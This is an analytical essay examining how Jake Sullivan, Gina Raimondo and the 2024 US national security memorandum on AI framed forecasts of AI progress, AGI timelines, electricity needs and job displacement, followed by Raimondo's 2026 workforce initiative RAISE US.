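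Some of the orders are better evidence of what the drafters expected, which was that models would change quickly. Once the Energy Department received a frontier model at a suitable level of classification, it had at most 30 days to complete its first evaluation of nuclear and radiological risks. A limit that short makes sense if new models arrive often and a slow evaluation would soon be out of date. The drafters also put the detailed rules for agencies' use of AI in the companion framework, which, as CSIS notes, is easier to amend than the memorandum. The White House said officials could update the framework regularly to keep pace with technical advances.

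The drafters also expected the changes to continue. AISI was to build an "enduring capability" for testing, which Withers contrasted with the many one-time reports that Biden had ordered in 2023. Testing each new generation of models makes sense if models keep improving. It would also be useful if one of those generations turned out to be AGI, but the drafters included no instructions for that event. If AISI or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations.

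This mild response doesn't prove that nobody in the White House took AGI seriously, because the president had limited powers. The tests were voluntary, the orders had to be consistent with existing law, and any new spending required money from Congress. CSET's Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks that AISI had to complete, alone or with others, within a year. Before the memorandum, AISI's work had been limited to guidance and best practices, and he warned that it lacked significant funding and staff. An administration convinced that AGI was two years away would presumably have wanted a much larger institute, but it could not have created one by memorandum.

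The memorandum also ordered AISI to develop or recommend, by April 2025, ways of measuring what AI systems could do in science, mathematics, computer programming and "general reasoning". In his CNAS comment on this order, Withers wrote that the main weakness of the models of the time, compared with people, was that they lost coherence or returned to unproductive approaches during long tasks. He thought that overcoming this could prove transformative in fields from autonomous hacking to weapons research. AISI's measures could help the government track such progress and estimate when AGI might arrive, but they were not due until six months after the memorandum.

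## Sullivan's range of forecasts and the case for preparing for all of them

On the day the White House released the memorandum, Sullivan said at National Defense University that AI differed from electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet in three ways: it was developing faster, its future growth was far more uncertain, and private companies were leading the work. He gave his own view of the speed but mostly reported other people's views about future growth.

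### "Breathtaking" speed

Sullivan said the technical frontier of AI was advancing "more rapidly than we've seen with other technologies" and called the speed of change "breathtaking". He made both claims as his own, without hedging. But they describe the present, and a technology can improve quickly for decades and then stall. Airliners, for example, got much faster between the 1930s and the 1960s and have gained almost no speed since.

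Sullivan's main evidence was protein folding, where the number of known or predicted structures had risen more than a thousandfold in four years. He asked the officers to "imagine that same pace of change" in the sciences that affected their work, such as nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth, but he didn't predict that it would happen.

Protein folding was also an unusually favourable case for AI. DeepMind could train its system on structures that other scientists had spent decades working out, and could check its predictions against known answers. Rocket engineers have no comparable library, and they still have to build the rocket and see whether it flies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted such limits even in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his very optimistic essay of October 2024. He wrote that more intelligence may not speed up experiments on cells and animals, and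 that some fields lack the necessary data. He praised DeepMind's protein system, but the future AI he had in mind would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing and running the experiments.

Sullivan said that an AI application officials were working on that day "could look fundamentally different six weeks from now". He was describing a possibility for a single application. Software built on a model can change completely when the next model comes out, even if AI in general has advanced only a little. Later in the speech he said that systems were improving "every few months", which is slower and probably closer to what he believed. The six-week remark makes most sense as a warning to people who buy software for the government, because they may spend two years on a contract for something that is obsolete when it arrives.

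Sullivan was firmer about war. He said AI was already changing logistics, the search for software flaws and the analysis of intelligence, and he saw applications "looming on the horizon" that "will transform the way our military trains and fights". He made this forecast in his own voice and without a "may", though he gave no date. He was predicting transformative AI in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrowest sense, a lasting change in one important domain, not AGI. He then said that officials could not predict the form or speed of some other changes.

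### Tens or hundreds of gigawatts

Sullivan said he was certain that the country had to build much more AI infrastructure within a few years and find "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of additional clean power, or it would risk falling behind.

A gigawatt is about the output of one nuclear reactor, and CSIS put total US generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts. Another 20 gigawatts would add 1.6% to that, and 200 would add 16%. CSIS calculated that AI might use as much as a quarter of US electricity if the upper end of Sullivan's range came true. The country had not expanded its infrastructure so much so quickly for many decades. AI's share of electricity use would exceed its share of capacity because many power stations stand idle for part of the day, while data centres run day and night.

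AI companies had been asking for power on something like this scale. In September 2024, OpenAI gave officials a document on the economic and national security benefits of 5-gigawatt data centres, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024). Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* that each would cost around $100 billion and hold two million AI chips. Joe Dominguez, head of the power company Constellation Energy, had heard that OpenAI wanted five to seven of them, or 25 to 35 gigawatts in all. Sullivan's "tens" of gigawatts therefore roughly matched what one company wanted, and his "hundreds" was several times that.

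Dominguez did not believe even one 5-gigawatt site was feasible, and certainly not soon enough to help with national security. Sullivan wanted the power within a few years but did not discuss whether anyone could build the capacity.

Sullivan's claim of certainty was also narrower than it seemed. He said it was certain that a failure to build would create a risk, and it is hard to imagine an outcome that would disprove this. If the country built almost nothing and kept its lead anyway, he could still say that it had run the risk and been lucky.

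The gigawatt figures are still some of the best evidence in the speech of what Sullivan expected. Someone who thought AI progress was about to stop might well want tens of gigawatts, because running existing models for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of electricity, but would have much less reason to want hundreds of gigawatts. However, Sullivan named both amounts, and he may have been passing on what the industry planned to build. Elsewhere in the speech he mentioned companies' plans to invest hundreds of billions of dollars around the world.

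### Two forecasts and no endorsement

Sullivan said that experts gave him a range of opinions when he asked what to expect next. At one end, some believed that the AI revolution had barely started. They expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves to unlock paths we didn't know existed", possibly "well within this decade". At the other end, experts believed that progress had levelled off or soon would, or would at least slow considerably, and that the more dramatic breakthroughs were further away. In the White House transcript, Sullivan says they believe AI "isn't a growth spurt, but it has or soon will plateau". This makes little sense, and he probably said that AI is *in* a growth spurt.

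Sullivan added that people who expected a plateau still thought AI was important. They argued that, for the foreseeable future, the "last-mile work" of applying existing capabilities would matter most.

"Well within this decade" is the closest either Sullivan's speech or the memorandum comes to giving a date for very powerful AI. It presumably means 2027 or 2028, or 2029 at the latest. But Sullivan attributed the forecast to "some experts" instead of making it himself, and by his account even they said only that fast growth "could" happen. He added that "if they're right", the country "could be on the cusp" of one of the greatest technological shifts in history.

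A conditional sentence commits the speaker to very little, just as someone who says "if this lottery ticket wins, we'll be rich" is not predicting a win. Suppose an officer in the audience gave the optimistic experts a 30% chance of being right and took "could" to mean even odds, as the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey most often did. That officer would put the chance of a historic shift at 15%. A colleague who trusted the experts completely would put it at 50%, and nothing Sullivan had said would correct either estimate.

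Later in the speech, Sullivan reported that Biden often predicted more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty, and added, "He's right." He left the experts' forecast conditional, without a similar endorsement. Biden's prediction covers all technology, though, so nothing definite about AI follows from it.

Sullivan called the uncertainty about AI "unprecedented". If he was sincere, he can't have been confident in the forecasts at either end of the spectrum, because someone who is 95% sure of a plateau is not very uncertain. He must have thought each had a large enough chance of being right to worry about, though he never put a number on it.

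Sullivan said the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities for where AI was headed "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He did not link any particular capability to any of those years, so the list is not a forecast like other people's predictions of AGI by 2027. The years are dates by which the government should be ready for whatever has happened. He had less than three months left in office, so nearly all of that period would fall under his successors.

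He may have said more that morning. The White House transcript stops as he thanks the audience and looks forward to "the conversation". The official recording, *APNSA Sullivan AI Fireside Chat Hosted by National Defense University* (Hinton, 2024), lasts just under 64 minutes, but the published speech takes about half an hour to deliver. Breaking Defense's news report *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* quotes remarks that are not in the transcript and probably come from the discussion. In one, Sullivan describes two or three months of exchanges with Biden over the memorandum, in which the president asked how anyone could be sure that agencies would enforce the new rules in a crisis. The quoted remarks do not favour either forecast, but someone in the audience could easily have asked Sullivan which one he believed.

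### Who expected fast progress

Amodei was the clearest example of an expert at the fast end. He disliked the term AGI and wrote instead of "powerful AI", which he thought "could come as early as 2026". As Amodei defined it, such a system would have these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering.
- It can do anything that a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment.
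- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

This goes well beyond the usual meaning of AGI. It is also much more specific than Sullivan's account of the fast-progress view, in which he mentions no tasks and makes no comparison with people.

Amodei also hedged, writing that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could take much longer. He then set timing aside and assumed for the rest of the essay that it would come reasonably soon. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, a news report on the essay, concluded that he had no clear timeline. That is a little harsh, because although he was not predicting 2026, an earliest plausible date is still useful to a planner.

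Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was vaguer about the date but more confident of the outcome. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) quotes his September 2024 essay: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". Altman added that it might take longer but that he was confident of getting there. Morris calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 nearly fourteen. Counting from September 2024, the range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038.

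On most readings, Altman's date falls after the decade that Sullivan mentioned. But Altman was writing about superintelligence, and presumably expected AGI to arrive first. His essay is therefore compatible with the fast-progress view, though it doesn't quite state it.

Other company leaders expected AGI later. Lockwood's collection of predictions includes one from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035, and one from the head of the Chinese company Baidu that it was more than ten years away. An official who consulted only the people building these systems would still have heard estimates about a decade apart.

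### Who expected a plateau

The best-known sceptic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued since 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Six months before the speech, he disputed the claim that language models' capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He pointed out that the study behind the claim had instead measured how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance was falling.

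The distinction between efficiency and capability matters for Sullivan's word "exponentially". Suppose a developer needs half as much computing power each year to match the same model. Efficiency is then growing exponentially, and after five years the developer needs only one thirty-second as much computing power, but its latest model may be no more capable than the first. Capability also has no agreed unit, so people can't count its doublings as they can with computing power.

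A few weeks after the speech, Marcus announced in *CONFIRMED* that language models had reached diminishing returns. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had said that developers were adding chips at the same rate without getting the same improvements, and a report that progress had slowed with OpenAI's next model, Orion. Marcus still wrote that reliable AI was "surely achievable" but said it might require researchers to start again with a different approach. His view fits Sullivan's description of people who thought dramatic breakthroughs were further away.

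The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were closer to the other half of Sullivan's description, about last-mile work. Their June 2024 essay "AI Scaling Myths", excerpted in New Savanna's *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), disputed the popular belief that existing trends would continue for many more orders of magnitude and perhaps lead to AGI. They argued that developers seemed to be running out of good training data and were under market pressure to build smaller models. In August, *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) said that companies should work on cost, reliability, privacy, safety and user interfaces, most of which is last-mile work.

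By December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor would not predict a plateau. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they called it premature to declare the end of scaling, despite press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. They thought it impossible to say whether progress in capabilities would slow down. But they maintained that capability had very little to do with AI's effects on society, because companies took so long to build useful products and people took even longer to adopt them. A food delivery app that worked only 80% of the time would be useless, however clever it was. They thought it might take a decade or more to make full use of existing AI.

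The plateau view, as Sullivan described it, combines two beliefs that can be held separately. Marcus thought the capabilities of language models were levelling off. Narayanan and his co-authors took no position on that and thought the use of AI would lag either way. Someone could accept Amodei's date for powerful AI and still agree with them that most offices would look much the same for years afterwards. Sullivan made the disagreement look simpler than it was by putting both beliefs at one end of a single spectrum.

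### The executives and their influence

Sullivan said that over four years he had talked with "scientists and entrepreneurs, lab CEOs and hyperscalers", as well as researchers, engineers and civil society advocates. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft. One of these conversations on the public record is a meeting about power for AI data centres, which he attended with Raimondo and Buchanan on September 12, 2024, six weeks before the speech. The White House (2024) named the twelve industry participants, who included Altman, Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nine came from technology or data-centre companies and three from the electricity industry. The same day, the White House announced a task force on data-centre infrastructure, which the National Security Council would help lead.

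More than thirty public interest groups complained to Biden about the guest list. In a letter that the National Consumer Law Center signed and published (NCLC, 2024), they said that nobody had spoken for climate, labour or consumer groups. They also objected that the government was suing several of the invited companies for breaking antitrust laws.

The executives had access to Sullivan, and some of them used it to ask for help with electricity. He then gave electricity a prominent place in his speech, describing it much as OpenAI had, as a matter of competition with rivals. The meeting probably made some difference to him.

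The meeting with the executives doesn't show that they persuaded Sullivan that AGI was near. The readout lists clean energy, permits and jobs among the topics and mentions no forecast of what AI would be able to do. The executives also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. If Sullivan had simply adopted their outlook, he would probably not have given equal time to the view that AI progress would plateau, which was bad news for companies raising money on the promise of better models. In 2025 he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he had also consulted AI sceptics, investors and academics.

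But AI and cloud companies would benefit even if Sullivan didn't choose their forecast. His main request to the officers was that they adopt AI faster, which would bring those companies business whether the technology advanced quickly or not at all.

### Three premises and their weak points

Sullivan did not set out his case for preparing as a formal argument, but it seems to rest on three premises:

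1. Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress.
2. The government cannot tell in advance which of them are right.
3. Being unprepared for fast progress would cost more than preparing for it needlessly.

If all three premises are true, the government should prepare for fast progress even if it thinks a plateau is more likely. Sullivan stated the first outright and nearly stated the second. He never stated the third, though his warning about the "risk of strategic surprise" suggests he accepted it.

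The first premise is true, but the disagreement may mean less than it appears, because many of the people predicting fast progress were selling AI. Narayanan and colleagues urged policymakers to stop deferring to industry insiders about the future of technology. They argued that company leaders' private knowledge puts them at most a few months ahead of outsiders, which matters little in a three-year forecast. Insiders had also been badly wrong about self-driving cars. If Sullivan had ignored everyone with a commercial interest in fast progress, his range of forecasts might have been much narrower.

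The range would still not have narrowed to a single forecast, however. Narayanan and his co-authors warned against both hype and too much pessimism about scaling, and they expected rapid short-term gains from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Critics who say a slowdown is impossible to predict have not given the government grounds to rule out fast progress.

As for the second premise, the government could gather its own evidence as well as listen to experts. It could test new models, ask companies for unpublished results, and track whether each generation improved by as much as the previous one had. After two or three generations, officials would know much more about which experts were right, so it might make sense to wait.

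Waiting is a problem because some preparations take years. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant, after its owner restarts it. Meyer reports that this would supply 835 megawatts, starting in 2028. If it takes about four years to get less than one gigawatt from an existing reactor, a government that wants tens of gigawatts by the end of the decade has to decide before it knows which experts are right. Waiting makes more sense for measures that officials can take quickly, such as writing a new rule on how agencies use chatbots.

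The third premise is the weakest, because preparing can cost a great deal and the cost often falls on people who had no say in the decision. NCLC and the other signatories wrote that data centres were keeping coal plants open that would otherwise have closed, and were likely to raise household electricity bills. States had given the companies exemptions from sales and property taxes, and the cost of these incentives had risen by hundreds or thousands of per cent in Washington, Illinois and Virginia. The signatories regarded the benefits as "speculative corporate profits". If progress stalled, the public would have paid for power stations and tax breaks that it didn't need.

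Marcus wrote that US policy on AI had been driven largely by hype and the assumption that bigger language models would keep bringing the same returns, while other approaches received very little investment. If a rival country found a better approach, the United States could "easily be outfoxed". On this view, preparing for fast progress in language models uses up money and talent that the country might need if progress came from somewhere else.

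Both objections are strong against building hundreds of gigawatts of power stations but much weaker against testing models or training staff. The third premise is therefore a separate claim about each measure the government might take, and Sullivan's call to be ready for "every scenario" is no help in deciding which preparations are worth their cost.

### How likely does fast progress have to be?

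Invented numbers make the third premise more exact. Suppose preparing for fast progress costs 1 unit, whether or not fast progress comes. If it comes, an unprepared government suffers 10 units of damage, all of which preparation would have prevented. If progress levels off, an unprepared government loses nothing.

The average cost of not preparing is then 10 multiplied by the probability of fast progress:

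| Chance of fast progress | Average cost of not preparing | Cost of preparing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1 | Not preparing |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | Preparing |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | Preparing |

Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of fast progress exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the damage it would prevent. In this case, that threshold is 10%.

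An outsider who knows these costs and sees the government prepare can conclude that officials thought fast progress at least 10% likely. The preparation doesn't show what officials forecast, because an official who put the chance at 15% and expected a plateau would give the same orders as one who put it at 90%.

The lowest probability at which officials would prepare depends on figures that outsiders usually have to guess. If officials thought preparation would cost 1 unit and prevent 100 units of damage, they would prepare at any probability above 1%. If they thought it would prevent only 5 of 10 units of damage, the probability would have to be above 20%. Sullivan estimated neither the cost nor the damage, so nobody can calculate this minimum from his speech.

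The example does show that his requests for expensive preparations are more informative. If preparing cost 4 units rather than 1, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of fast progress were above 40%, so a government that went ahead would be revealing much more confidence in fast progress. The memorandum's orders for testing therefore reveal little, since tests are cheap, while a plan to add hundreds of gigawatts to the grid ought to reveal a lot.

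Sullivan's call for more electricity is weaker evidence of what he expected from AI than it would be if his government were paying most of the cost. He said in the speech that taxpayers did not have to cover the full bill for training AI. Private companies would build the data centres, and much of the remaining cost would fall on electricity customers and on the states that had granted the tax breaks. An official whose government pays only a small part of the cost has reason to ask for a great deal of electricity even if fast progress is quite unlikely.

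His call for faster adoption is even weaker evidence of what he expected. Sullivan warned that the United States might have the best models and still lose "because we didn't put it on the field". An official who expected explosive progress would want agencies to get used to AI quickly, but so would one who expected a plateau, since the advantage would then go to whichever country made the best use of the models it already had.

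## Raimondo on AI that could replace human work

Sullivan left open how capable AI would become. Less than four weeks later, in San Francisco, Raimondo described a capability far beyond anything then on sale and argued that people could decide what came of it. She said earlier technologies had automated certain tasks and disrupted the job market, but workers had found new jobs over time. She said that "AI is different" and had "the potential to replace the human mind", and with it "all of us and our work".

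### How close the speech came to AGI

A machine that replaced the human mind would meet the usual definition of AGI. Neither the memorandum nor Sullivan's account of the fast-progress view comes as close to describing AGI. The phrase "all of us and our work" goes further, since much work is physical as well as mental. It sounds more like the full automation of labour, which AI researchers in the 2023 survey did not expect until the next century.

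| Claim in the prepared text | What capability? | By when? | How probable? | Whose voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could replace the human mind and human work | At least AGI | No date | "Potential" | Raimondo's own |
| AI could cause human extinction | Unclear | No date | "Could" | "Some experts" |
| A transition is coming | Unclear | No date | Treated as certain | Raimondo's own |
| Hundreds of millions of AIs help to solve the hardest problems | Useful help, level unclear | No date | A hope | Raimondo's own |

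The word "potential" qualifies the claim about the human mind but doesn't indicate how likely it is to come true. That potential could go unrealised because nobody manages to build such a machine, or because people build one and choose not to use it that way. Sullivan was uncertain about the technology, whereas Raimondo hardly discussed whether researchers would succeed and spent most of the speech on what people ought to do.

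She was more guarded about the claim of extinction, attributing it to experts who "worry" that AI "could go off the rails". The attribution was fair, since TIME named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize that year for his work on AI, among the experts who feared that humanity might be unable to control AGI. On a panel at the same event, Amodei called loss of control a serious concern.

Raimondo's firmest statement was about "the transition that is coming". She spoke in her own voice and without a "may", but she described the transition only by asking for honesty about "the magnitude of change". That could mean anything from the gradual spread of software that drafts letters to the end of paid work. Her remedies suggest something in between. She called for new training programmes and an education system that serves people throughout a long career, and retraining workers would have little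 point if a machine could replace them at any job.

Raimondo mentioned "hundreds of millions of AIs deployed everywhere" when describing how things might go well. The number describes how widely people would use AI but not how capable it would be, since even a mediocre program can run on hundreds of millions of devices. In her modest examples, AI would help doctors interpret ultrasounds and CT scans, relieve teachers of paperwork, and speed up work on cancer drugs. She said that 97% of these drugs never make it out of clinical trials, and that bringing cures forward by "even one year" could save millions of lives. "Even" makes the year a minimum, but someone who expected machines to rival the best medical researchers soon would probably have mentioned a bigger gain.

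Raimondo also said that "we are still early in AI's development". She probably meant that it was not too late to make decisions, because she went straight on to say that there were decisions to make. The remark could also mean that human-level machines were far off, or that most of the progress was still to come.

### The prepared text and the spoken words

TIME quoted Raimondo as telling the audience that AI "has the potential to replace the human mind", so she did deliver the strongest claim in her prepared text. The magazine did not make clear that the claim was about jobs. It quoted the claim alongside her argument that safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation. It did not quote the passages on extinction, the coming transition or the hundreds of millions of AIs, so the evidence for those is the prepared text.

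The two versions of Raimondo's remarks differ most clearly on speed. In the prepared text, she called it neither right nor smart to rush AI forward without considering the consequences. When she spoke, she said that advancing AI was right, but that doing it as fast as possible "just because we can" wasn't smart. Endorsing progress and dropping the moral objection to haste made her remarks friendlier to the companies in the room, but didn't change her view of what AI might be able to do.

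### The argument from choice

"My primary point today is that we have a choice," Raimondo said. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are developing AI, and they will decide what it looks like.
2. Nobody would choose to let it replace them, cause widespread unemployment or compromise global security.
3. People can therefore avoid these outcomes if they keep their eyes open and choose deliberately.

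Raimondo's remarks are a warning and an appeal, not a forecast. Her argument makes sense only if AI might become able to replace people, because nobody has to decide against using a machine that can't exist. She must have thought there was some chance of such a machine, but she didn't say in the speech how large that chance was or how soon the machine might arrive.

Raimondo told the people who build and test AI, "You must develop a technology that helps working people." She wanted them to act, which gave her a reason to make the danger vivid, so "replace the human mind" may partly be rhetoric. But many of her listeners worked on these systems every day and could have recognised an absurd exaggeration.

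The weak point of the argument is the word "we", because millions of people make separate decisions about AI, and the result may be one that none of them would have picked. Raimondo's own example, which she offered as a lesson about unchecked markets, has this problem. She said that companies had optimised their supply chains solely for efficiency and profit, and that American workers had watched their jobs disappear and their communities crumble. No one chose that outcome for the communities, since each company was only choosing a cheaper supplier.

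An invented example shows how the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose an economy has two large employers, A and B, and their workers are also their customers. Each employer can keep its staff or replace them with AI, with these profits in millions of dollars:

| | B keeps its staff | B replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its staff | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
| A replaces its staff | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

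If B keeps its staff, A earns 14 by replacing its own instead of 10 by keeping them. If B replaces its staff, A earns 7 by doing the same instead of 5. B faces the same choice, so both companies replace their workers. Sales then fall because so many customers have lost their wages, and each company earns 7 when it could have earned 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It would disappear if the laid-off workers soon found equally good jobs elsewhere, as they had after earlier technologies, but Raimondo argued that this might not happen with AI.

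A government can change the outcome by taxing each employer 5 for replacing its staff. Each employer then earns more by keeping its staff, whether the other keeps its own (10 rather than 9) or replaces them (5 rather than 2), so both keep them. This is a real choice, which supports Raimondo's argument, but only a body with power over both employers can make it. If B is in another country and pays no such tax, B will still replace its workers. A will keep its own and earn 5, less than the 7 it would have earned with no tax.

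One company therefore could not make Raimondo's choice for the whole economy, and one country could make it only by giving something up. How much it would give up also depends on the choice. American hospitals can decide to use AI to help doctors rather than replace them, whatever Chinese hospitals do. Raimondo also wanted to slow the development of AI, which is much harder for one country to do alone. She asked for AI "at a pace that allows us to adjust", although she had said earlier in the speech that her argument wasn't about slowing innovation.

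Two months before she spoke in San Francisco, Raimondo had told TIME for its profile *Gina Raimondo* (2024) that the best protection for national security was to ensure that the United States "always maintains our lead". Under that policy, the United States could slow down only as far as it could without losing its lead to its nearest rival. The San Francisco meeting brought together safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. The day before she spoke, the congressional commission had called for a race to AGI. TIME reported that on the day of her speech, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's step-by-step reasoning model o1.

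Her government also could not enforce its side of the choice. Raimondo said that developers should not release a system unless somebody could certify that it was safe, but she also described AISI as "not a regulator". That week, AISI and its British counterpart shared early results from tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards against harmful requests. AISI could report this, but it had no authority to keep the model off the market. Amodei said at the event that he supported making tests of advanced systems mandatory, which would have required a new law or regulation.

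### Commerce's language earlier in 2024

The Commerce Department had published several statements about advanced AI that year, but none had gone as far. In April, when the American and British governments agreed that their safety institutes would work together, Raimondo called AI "the defining technology of our generation" (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). The smartphone could arguably be described the same way, so the phrase doesn't imply a machine that can think. By November she was calling AI the defining technology of the century, a bigger claim but no more specific about what AI would be able to do.

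In May, she released a strategic vision for AISI based on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* quotes her on AI's "lifechanging potential" and its "very real dangers", but does not say how capable AI would become. The announcement also lists a lack of standard metrics for frontier AI among the problems AISI had to solve. Without an agreed way to measure the best existing models, AISI was poorly placed to predict when later models would match people.

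The reporting rule proposed in September, published in the Federal Register (2024), was much more exact, but it was mostly about computing power. The department had already sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January. Companies would now have to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the executive order's threshold, or planned to within six months. The same would apply to owners of computing clusters with fast enough connections and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold for a model.

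The rule took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the same order, so it described a level of danger. Officials also wanted the results of companies' tests for dangerous abilities, including whether a model could copy or spread itself, but they did not compare any model with a human being.

In explaining why the rule would not burden small businesses, the department did give a forecast with a rough date. It expected AI to advance "over the next few years". It estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them rich technology firms, and that the number would rise as the technology advanced. The department might then raise the thresholds, which would limit the increase. As a prediction about AI, this commits the department to very little. Elsewhere in the rule, it wrote more firmly that dual-use foundation models "will likely drive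 significant advances" in industries on which national defence depends, but it gave no date.

Other department statements described how fast AI was advancing. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* quotes a description of AI as "progressing rapidly" from a statement on the rule. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), Raimondo spoke of using every available means to keep pace with "rapid advancements". None of these texts uses the term AGI.

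None of them mentions AI taking people's jobs either. Until November, Raimondo and her department warned mainly about unsafe systems and misuse. In her September interview with TIME, she worried about powerful technology in "the wrong hands" and gave cybercrime and bioterrorism as examples. In the San Francisco speech, she repeated those worries but gave far more attention to work. She had nothing to lose by being blunt, since she had two months left in office and no labour policy of her own to defend, though this may not be why she changed her emphasis.

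As outgoing secretary, Raimondo also gave a rough time frame, saying in Rhode Island PBS's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Offers a Parting Shot at Trump* that AI was "by far the single biggest disruptive force" in the economy "now and for the decade to come". Her forecast was firm, but the disruption she went on to describe was companies scrambling to fit AI into their accounting, sales and research, which they could do with systems far short of AGI.

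### RAISE US and the 2026 statements

In March 2026, The New York Times published Raimondo's *America Cannot Withstand the Economic Shock That’s Coming* (2026). She began with her father, who lost his job of thirty years at 56 when a watch factory in Providence, Rhode Island, moved its production overseas. Millions of Americans, she wrote, "may soon find themselves jobless and without prospects". The San Francisco speech had included no timeframe for job losses. Here she wrote "soon", though she still hedged with "may".

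Raimondo attributed the essay's firmest claim to other people. She wrote that leaders in politics and business "tell me this crisis is coming", and in the next sentence she refused to accept that an unemployment crisis was inevitable. In an edited version published by the Indian newspaper DT Next, the leaders "acknowledge this crisis", which implies that it is a fact. Near the end, however, the same version calls mass unemployment only "a potential crisis on the horizon". In June, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reported that Raimondo herself had said a crisis was coming. The essay's headline also refers to a shock "that's coming", but newspaper editors usually write headlines.

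That June, Raimondo and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that works with states and employers to retrain workers and find them new jobs. It began with more than $500 million in commitments and had partnerships with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. By late October, commitments had passed $735 million, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026).

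Raimondo's statements at the launch of RAISE US were inconsistent about timing. In the Rockefeller Foundation's announcement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), she said the transition "could be disruptive, and it's already underway". But in a podcast interview released the same day, Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she said only that there was "a good chance there will be a transition" and that there was certainly no crisis yet. She told Chalfant (2026), in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, that companies would need "a little bit of time" to reorganise around AI before any large disruption of the labour market.

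Raimondo warned of large job losses but did not predict their scale. In Boak (2026), *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*, she speaks of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". On the podcast, she asked listeners to imagine that 15 million or even 40 million workers suddenly lost their jobs in three years' time, and added, "I'm not saying that'll happen." The lower figure was well within the range of published estimates, such as a Boston Consulting Group analysis from April, cited by Boak, which put the possible loss at up to 25 million American jobs over five years. Raimondo said she had spent a year or more asking leading economists and AI executives what would happen, and had concluded that nobody knew.

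Raimondo's later claims about AI itself were more modest. In 2024, she said AI might replace the human mind and break the old pattern in which workers eventually found new jobs. In June 2026, she expected that pattern to continue. AI would create "new jobs and new industries", she said in a remark quoted by TNW (2026), though she worried about "a window where people could get hurt" in the meantime. Her examples were a call centre worker and a mid-level accountant whose tasks an AI agent might take over. She told Masters of Scale that AI was probably in "the second inning" of a nine-inning baseball game, much as she had earlier said it was still early in its development. The 2024 speech suggests an expectation of AGI more strongly than her later statements do, although the later ones are more urgent.

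Raimondo also gave up on controlling the pace of AI. In her March essay she rejected slowing innovation as an answer, and on the podcast she said of slowing AI down, "I don't even know what that means". She then asked how anyone could do it globally, which is the main objection to her request in San Francisco for a pace that allowed people to adjust. She still wanted the government to test models before release.

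The remaining choice was how employers use AI. Raimondo called this "a collective action problem" and pointed out that companies need customers with money to spend, as in the example of the two employers. In a TED talk excerpted in Nawaz and Merchant's *Nonprofit aims to help displaced workers as businesses adopt artificial intelligence*, she complained that a company can lay off workers today and see its share price surge tomorrow. She wanted a system in which "it's more expensive to abandon workers than to retrain them". This argument is stronger than the one she made in 2024 because it includes a way to change companies' incentives.

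The new position also suited her sponsors. The main technology partners of RAISE US were Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, and none of them would have wanted to fund a campaign to slow AI down. There is no good reason to think the donations changed her mind, because RAISE US takes no corporate money for its policy research and Raimondo had rejected a slowdown in print more than three months before the launch. But a fundraiser benefits from presenting the problem as both serious and solvable, as Raimondo did.

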